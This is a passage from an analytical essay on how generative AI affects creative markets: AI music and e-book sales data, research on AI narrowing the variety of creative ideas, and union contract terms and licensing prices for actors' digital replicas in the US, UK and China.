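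Sales supported this, as new artists and independent labels, which mostly released music that the major companies had passed over, took a growing share of the best-sellers. Online reviews helped listeners find them, as did personalised radio, which could try a new song on a few people likely to enjoy it instead of playing it to a whole city.

This is good evidence that cheap production can bring unknown artists to an audience, but weaker evidence that it helps them earn a living. Recorded music revenue fell 70% worldwide between 1999 and the time of the study, so more artists were sharing less money. The musicians also still had to play, so the number of people who could make a recording limited the number of new ones.

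AI has largely removed that limit. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks have 2% of streams and 85% of those are still fraudulent, real people listening to AI tracks account for 0.3% of all streams.

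Comparing uploads with streams exaggerates listeners' lack of interest in AI music. People play songs from every decade, so the newest uploads would have a small share of streams whoever made them. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, treating an honest newcomer who generates a good song the same as a fraudster, so these tracks can't get the kind of help that independent musicians got in the 2000s. Sound quality doesn't seem to be the problem, since 97% of people in a survey that Deezer commissioned couldn't tell AI songs from human ones.

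### What has happened to books since 2022

Books offer a closer test of how AI affects newcomers, because economists can follow individual authors. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) studies e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. It uses the number of reader ratings to measure how widely people read each book.

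Average readership fell, but there may still have been more good books. If 100 of 1,000 new books used to find a decent readership and now 150 of 3,000 do, the success rate has halved but readers have 50 more books they like. Similarly, the researchers found that the 100 most-read new books in each category each month were no better than before, but the next thousand were.

Most of the gain came from authors who had published before the AI tools arrived. They released more books, including more well-read ones, while those who started afterwards mostly wrote books that few people read. The first version of the paper estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit from the book market by a quarter to a half. The revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain from AI books modest.

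The effect on authors' income looks worse. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the novels to their daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 11.3% of the revenue. However, their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

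Revenue per selling book, counting each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale, fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Weak AI books pulling down the average can't explain the fall, because books with no AI text also earned less in seven of the eight, all except the group covering fantasy and horror, which AI text reached latest and least. Totals for the whole period are a less fair comparison. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, which would leave each title with less than half as much, but the sample includes only books published since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and exaggerates the growth in both.

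Human authors' lead was smaller in genres with more books on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where trying another book costs the reader nothing extra. Viewers of free microdramas can also try another title at no cost. The data are consistent with AI having caused the fall in revenue, but can't prove it. A few producers did very well, and the top byline for AI-heavy books made $1.7 million in sales from eight titles, before Amazon's commission.

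### Better work that is more alike

A newcomer's best chance is to make something that viewers can't find elsewhere, and AI tools may make that harder. *Zombie Scavenger* and *The Tale of the Peony* stood out for their style. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative than those written without it, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike.

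Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measured how the diversity of ideas changes as more people use AI. Participants wrote stories of three to five sentences or suggested why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Some worked alone, some edited an AI draft and some gave the AI their own draft to finish. The researchers also collected answers that the AI wrote alone. People working alone proposed that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing them. The AI repeatedly suggested a drifting sheet or wave of dark matter.

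Their measure of diversity is the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of writers uses AI, it is

D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

Suppose the average difference is 1 between two answers written without AI, 0.5 between two written with it, and 0.9 between one of each. When a quarter of writers use AI, diversity, measured as the average difference between any two answers, falls only to 0.93. It is 0.83 when half use AI and 0.5 when everybody does. Early users therefore reduce diversity only slightly, and most of the loss comes later, when AI-assisted answers are mainly compared with each other.

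In the experiment, people who copied the AI's answer would have got the best ratings for the least effort, but reduced diversity the most. People who wrote their own draft and let the AI finish it got better ratings than those who edited an AI draft, but saved hardly any time. Using several models and letting people go back and forth with the software preserved more diversity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) also found, in two randomised trials, that people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

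These were short written tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about a 50-minute film. But the microdrama industry resembles the least varied case, because most producers use one model and work fast. Caixin reports that Seedance's results look alike when the instructions aren't specific enough. Companies also copy successful AI dramas, and Yicai found versions with new names and slightly different subplots on several platforms.

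More AI work can increase the variety on sale. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images displaced other images in an online marketplace, but that the quality and variety of what people bought went up. So many new producers entered that the range widened, even if each one's work was less distinctive. Microdramas could develop in the same way if viewers reward the unusual ones.

That depends on producers making the effort. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped professional illustrators improve their pictures quickly at first, but that further effort then added much less than it did without AI. Many stopped early and accepted a worse final picture to save time. Tan Chen's team, at 150 yuan a minute, has even less reason to keep improving its work.

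## Who controls and is paid for a copied performance

When a producer generates a performance instead of filming one, the producer keeps the saving unless a law or contract entitles someone else to part of it. An actor whose face or voice the software copied may be entitled to a share. When the performer is synthetic, actors share in the saving only if a union has bargained for it.

### Replicas in the American studio contract

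SAG-AFTRA won consent and pay requirements for digital replicas in 2023, according to The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026). The Association of Talent Agents summarises those terms, and the contract that took effect in July 2026 fills gaps in them.

The main change to pay concerns replicas that the producer didn't make, such as one an actor already owns. Producers already needed the actor's consent and had to contribute to the union's benefit funds, but the fee was negotiable. The minimum fee is now the day rate of $1,283, and the actor earns residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

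The agents' summary doesn't link that minimum to how long the part would have taken to film. Two weeks on set would pay at least $8,912, so if a producer could use a replica for the same part for a single day's fee, they would save about 86% of the wage. Residuals would return some of that to the actor only if the programme kept selling. However, replica fees presumably count towards the union's health insurance, since producers pay benefit contributions on them. An actor could then qualify with 22 replica jobs a year and no filming, although producers are most likely to want replicas of people whom audiences already know.

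A producer may use a replica to alter a scene without asking the actor again, as long as the change stays within what the actor performed or the script contained. "Scripted" now covers only scripts that the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene. If an actor films a quarrel and a writer later turns it into a murder confession, the producer can no longer rely on the new script to make that change without asking the actor.

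Producers could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language without the actor's consent, but they will need consent for films and programmes that start principal photography from July 2027. This gives the on-screen actor a say, but not the voice actors who would have recorded the foreign versions.

During a strike, producers can't use an actor's replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Otherwise a studio could continue production with replicas of striking actors. Producers must also restrict access to replicas, and they stay responsible for a replica after transferring it unless the union approves the new owner. The rule on scanning is weaker, because a producer must have an "articulable business reason" to request a scan but doesn't have to volunteer that reason.

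### "Significant additional value"

Before the talks, people in Hollywood expected the union to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after Tilly Norwood. Under it, a production using a synthetic performer would pay a fund what a union member would have earned in the part. In *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios wouldn't consider the tax, because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

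The two sides agreed on a procedure instead. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declare that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain within a fixed timetable. If the union thinks a producer has broken these terms, it can go to arbitration, and the damages may exceed what a human would have earned.

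The producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a live actor and a replica. If a producer argued that a stunt was too dangerous for anyone to perform, the union could reply that a replica of a stunt performer would be just as safe, and the producer would owe that performer a fee for using it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. If he is right, hardly any synthetic performer should pass the test, except perhaps one playing a character who is artificial in the story.

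The two sides didn't define "significant additional value". The value must be to the film or programme, so a smaller wage bill alone presumably wouldn't count, but an arbitrator could disagree.

The lack of a cap on damages matters a good deal. Suppose a producer saves the $11,290 minimum for a guest part in an hour-long drama, and the union has an even chance of winning its case. If damages were capped at the fee, the producer would lose at most $5,645 on average and still come out at least $5,645 ahead. The producer would lose money on average only if the likely award were more than twice the fee. The contract allows an award that large but doesn't guarantee it.

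Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around studio bookings and other actors' schedules. He also argues that companies would be deterred because they can't predict how an arbitrator would rule. I find this plausible for big studios in the short run, but the deterrent would weaken after the first few rulings, especially if they favored the studios.

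The contract gives actors the least protection when their recordings are used to train AI systems. If a studio sells an unaffiliated company the right to train a commercial, public system on actors' performances, it must notify the union and discuss the licence on request. It doesn't need the actors' consent, and it owes them only what the union can negotiate. A studio that trains its own private model on its own films doesn't seem to have to notify the union at all. An actor could therefore lose a part to a character generated by software trained partly on that actor's work, and have no claim.

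These terms last until June 2030. The studios proposed four years instead of the usual three, and the union agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Live-action microdrama work in China collapsed within months of Seedance 2.0's release, so four years is a long time in this field. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that bargaining over individual productions lets both sides adapt as the technology changes. That works for disputes about a particular character, but the union can't strengthen the test before 2030 unless the studios agree.

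### Adverts and video games

The union's 2025 contracts for commercials may go further on synthetic performers. TheWrap writes that the Tilly Tax "will" discourage their use in commercials. This implies that advertisers have accepted some version of the tax, but the article gives no rate.

The advert contracts also add a category of use fees for audio streaming services such as Spotify and set up a project to develop automated monitoring of where adverts run, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). Actors lose use fees when an advert runs somewhere they don't know about. The problem is worse for an actor with a licensed replica, because a producer can use the replica to make new performances as well as rerun the old one.

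Video-game performers had to strike for 11 months, mainly over AI. In July 2025, 95% of those voting approved a contract that gave them pay rises and control over their likenesses (AP News, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly year-long strike*, 2025). Control is particularly valuable in games because a studio may want new lines from the same character for years after recording ends.

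### The British talks

In a ballot that closed in December 2025, Equity asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those who voted said they would, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The ballot wasn't binding, but Equity warned that it could take industrial action short of a strike, as the law firm Wiggin noted. Refusing a scan costs actors much less than striking because they keep working. The threat will lose force, though, because producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage.

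Equity's negotiated offer from Pact, the producers' trade body, followed in November 2026. Producers would pay actors for using their digital replicas and would need permission for each project. That would end what Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) calls "blanket consent", where one signature covers whatever the producer makes later. As in the American contract, producers couldn't use a replica during a strike if that use required the actor's consent.

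Equity didn't win explicit protection against the use of performances to train AI, or a requirement that producers delete replicas. Under the offer, a producer could therefore keep an actor's replica after the job, and the actor would have to rely on being able to refuse the next request to use it.

Under the offer, the agreement would also cover ten years of television use before further payments begin, down from 15. An actor in a programme first shown in 2027 could expect those payments from 2037 instead of 2042.

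Nearly 8,000 members could vote, and Equity recommended acceptance. The ballot closed on 30 November, but no result appears to have been published by early December. If members accepted, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. In June, members approved a separate agreement for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. That agreement requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance.

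Outside such agreements, British actors have little legal protection, because the law gives people no general right to their own image. The media lawyer John Enser said in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that someone who makes a fake from an actor's recorded voice has probably infringed somebody's rights. But those rights may belong to the film studio rather than the actor.

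On the day the ballot closed, Equity published an open letter asking the government for "personality rights". McKellen, Winslet and, by Equity's count, more than 5,000 members had signed it. The proposal would give performers the right to license their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement for agreed uses and periods. Anyone, famous or not, could object to an unauthorised replica. The government has promised to start consulting on replicas before the end of the year.

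### What producers ask actors to sign

Consent was already a common question for British actors by early 2024, when Ehlinger and colleagues ran the Glasgow survey. Producers had asked 19% of respondents whose primary occupation was performing (236 people) for replica material. The share was 16% across the whole sample, which includes people who perform less.

Of the 236, 77 said the producer hadn't asked them to sign a consent. Another 146 had been asked, and 51 of those described a general consent rather than one limited to the production. So in more than half of the cases, the producer asked for either no signed consent or a general one. Some of the 77 may have turned the request down before any paperwork arrived.

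Another 8% of the primary-occupation performers, 98 people, said somebody had used a digital lookalike or soundalike of them without their consent, and 37 of them said a professional producer had done it. The survey could count only the copies that performers had noticed, and a few performers may have mistaken a chance resemblance for a copy.

Of the performers who had tried to negotiate terms in the previous five years, 96 (14%) had tried to change a clause about AI, far fewer than had bargained over the fee. But 95% were pessimistic about AI's effect on their performing work, so lack of concern was not the reason. An actor who has just won a part may not want to begin by arguing with the producer.

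Better evidence of that fear comes from elsewhere in Europe. AEPO-ARTIS (2026), an association of performers' collecting societies, surveyed 2,382 professional actors in 11 EU countries. Only 19% had ever had a contract that entitled them to royalties or residuals from a producer, broadcaster or streaming service. The rest had worked for lump sums, and 81% of all the actors thought the lump sums they received were unfair.

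A 2019 European copyright directive was meant to address this. It entitled performers to "appropriate and proportionate" pay and let them demand information about a production's earnings and ask for a contract to be adjusted. Among actors with recurring payments, only 12% had received the yearly information producers owe them, and 6% had tried to get an adjustment. Both figures are probably based on about 450 people.

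Many respondents blamed blacklisting. One described having to sign a buy-out before the casting, and said anyone who refused the amount got no audition. A replica clause could easily be added to the same document, and the actor would then have legally consented to something they could not realistically refuse.

AEPO-ARTIS therefore wants a right to streaming payments that actors can't sign away, with collecting societies claiming the money. Its members would handle that money, so it isn't neutral, but its reasoning seems right to me, because a right that an actor has to enforce against a possible future employer won't do much good. In Britain, where union contracts are common, two-thirds of the Glasgow performers had received repeat payments from television abroad. The survey questions differ, and some of that money may have come through collecting societies, but union contracts probably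 explain much of the result.

### What a face costs in China

Chinese actors sell their likenesses without a union minimum, and Tang collected the prices.

| Whose face | Fee, yuan | What the producer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Dai Zongqi, a working actress | 500 | One year's use in AI dramas |
| Unknown people | 500 to 1,500 | One project, non-exclusive |
| Lower-tier actors and influencers | 3,000 to 5,000 | One project, non-exclusive |
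| People in a batch of 50 | 200 each (10,000 in total) | One drama, with permanent rights |
| Joey Wang, a retired star | Reportedly seven figures | Three years, for a video game |

Wang became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* in 1987 and retired in 2004. She licensed only how she looked in her twenties and thirties. If the reported sum was in yuan, she gets at least 333,000 yuan a year, more than 600 times what the director offered Dai.

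The gap between stars and unknown actors is so wide because producers can easily replace an unknown. A producer who wants players to recognise Joey Wang in a game has to pay the actor, but one who only needs a plausible shopkeeper can generate the character without copying a real person. An unknown actor's licence is therefore worth little more than the protection it gives against a complaint from someone the character happens to resemble.

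Still, a licence takes none of the actor's time. Yang's company, which makes cheap live-action dramas for Hongguo, can afford about 1,000 to 2,000 yuan per person for a five-day shoot. A project licence at 500 to 1,500 yuan can seem reasonable by comparison, particularly to an actor with no shoots.

Liu, a Shanghai casting agent, makes roughly this case for selling early. He thinks established actors should be careful, because each licence takes real roles away from them, but that unknown actors have little to lose. "Sell first, earn first," he told Tang. He expects prices to fall once producers have enough faces, and thinks a lucky few will get offers after their AI versions become famous. Liu works with AI production companies as well as live-action ones, so he benefits when actors take his advice.

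Xing Tang, a newcomer who works as an extra in Hengdian, is tempted to sell her face to AI but has doubts. She wonders what bargaining power she would have left once producers had bought it for "pennies". She also wants audiences to see her, and doesn't believe she can become a star this way.

A purely financial comparison can partly settle their disagreement. Selling makes sense if the fee is larger than the chance of later success multiplied by what the licence would cost a successful actor. For a 500 yuan fee and a 1% chance of success, that cost must be below 50,000 yuan. A one-year licence might meet this condition because it expires before most newcomers become famous, although the dramas made with it stay online. For permanent rights sold at 200 yuan, with the same chance of success, the limit is 20,000 yuan. Dai says that a few microdrama actors used to earn 40,000 to 50,000 yuan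 a day, so losing one day's work at that rate would make selling permanent rights a mistake.

Liu's warning about falling prices changes little here. If the price halves next year, an actor who waited has lost 250 yuan. His hope of a famous AI double depends on the contract, since a producer with permanent rights to a face doesn't need to make a better offer later.

Actors can rarely check the contract, let alone change it. Wang, a lawyer in Guangzhou, told Tang that one vague clause can make an actor's face permanently available for any use. When Dai asked to go through the standard agreement, the director refused. Dai would also have had to find any misuse herself.

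The main protection comes from the platform. In March 2026 a blogger who wears traditional Chinese dress discovered that a producer had based an AI villain on his photographs. The platform, Hongguo, removed the drama and barred the producer from uploading new ones for 15 days, a mild penalty for a company that can make a drama in a week. Hongguo says it has since reviewed 15,000 works for improper use of AI and acted against 670, or about 4.5%.

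### Whom equal pay would protect

SAG-AFTRA's main demand in 2026, according to The Week, was that a synthetic performance cost as much as a human one. Critics can object that this protects people who already have work, does little for those outside the union, and keeps out small producers who can't afford a cast.

The first part holds up reasonably well. Wu Qiang's figures for his Xi'an company show that an AI series cost less than a live-action one by roughly the cost of the actors. Adding the actors' pay to the AI version would make the two cost about the same, so the producer would have no financial reason to switch. As software gets cheaper, though, savings on sets and crew would make the AI version cheaper again. Under the Tilly Tax, the money would also go to a fund, not necessarily to the actor who would have played the part.

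The benefit to outsiders depends on where they look for work. In the United States, people usually join the union by getting a job on a union production, so a rule that reserves small parts for human actors also protects that way in. A beginner who relies on non-union adverts, corporate videos or microdramas gains nothing, because those producers haven't signed the union's agreement.

The contracts cover only some actors. According to Fortune (2023), about 60,000 of the 145,000 union members who could vote on the American studio contract worked under it in 2023. It binds only the studios and other producers who sign it. If a major studio starts making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to meet about terms, and if they can't agree, the union may publish advice for actors negotiating on their own. The Pact agreement likewise binds only producers who use it.

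For the same reason, equal pay wouldn't stop an independent amateur. Liu Ziyu could still make *Zombie Scavenger* for 3,000 yuan, about $450, whatever Hollywood agreed. But a small producer who wanted to hire a union actor would run into difficulty, because SAG-AFTRA expects its members to work only for producers who have signed. Suppose an American actor plays Hamlet in a film with nine generated supporting characters, each equivalent to one day's work. Equal pay for those characters would cost $11,547 at the ordinary day rate, or $2,313 at the ultra-low-budget rate, on top of perhaps a few hundred dollars for software. It would make sense for the producer to hire a non-union Hamlet instead, so a union member would lose a leading part because of the rule.

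The procedure that the studios accepted instead could have a similar effect if the union's low-budget agreements include it. A studio can tolerate a month of notice and bargaining, but Liu made his whole film in ten days. Exempting very small productions would solve most of this problem, and the union already charges them less for live actors.

The union replies that its rules are aimed at ordinary replacement. Crabtree-Ireland says they will keep synthetic performers "the exception in our industry instead of the rule", and that when a replica is used, a union member has at least consented and is paid. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the studio contract "a clear global minimum standard" and wanted to build on it in Britain.

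Some evidence supports Fleming. The Pact offer, made six months later, included the American ban on using replicas during strikes and the same rule limiting access to people with a "legitimate business need", so terms can evidently pass from one union to another. They haven't reached Dai, who has no union contract. Equity's proposed personality rights would help someone in her position only if a producer copied her, and a producer who generated an invented face for the part would owe her nothing.
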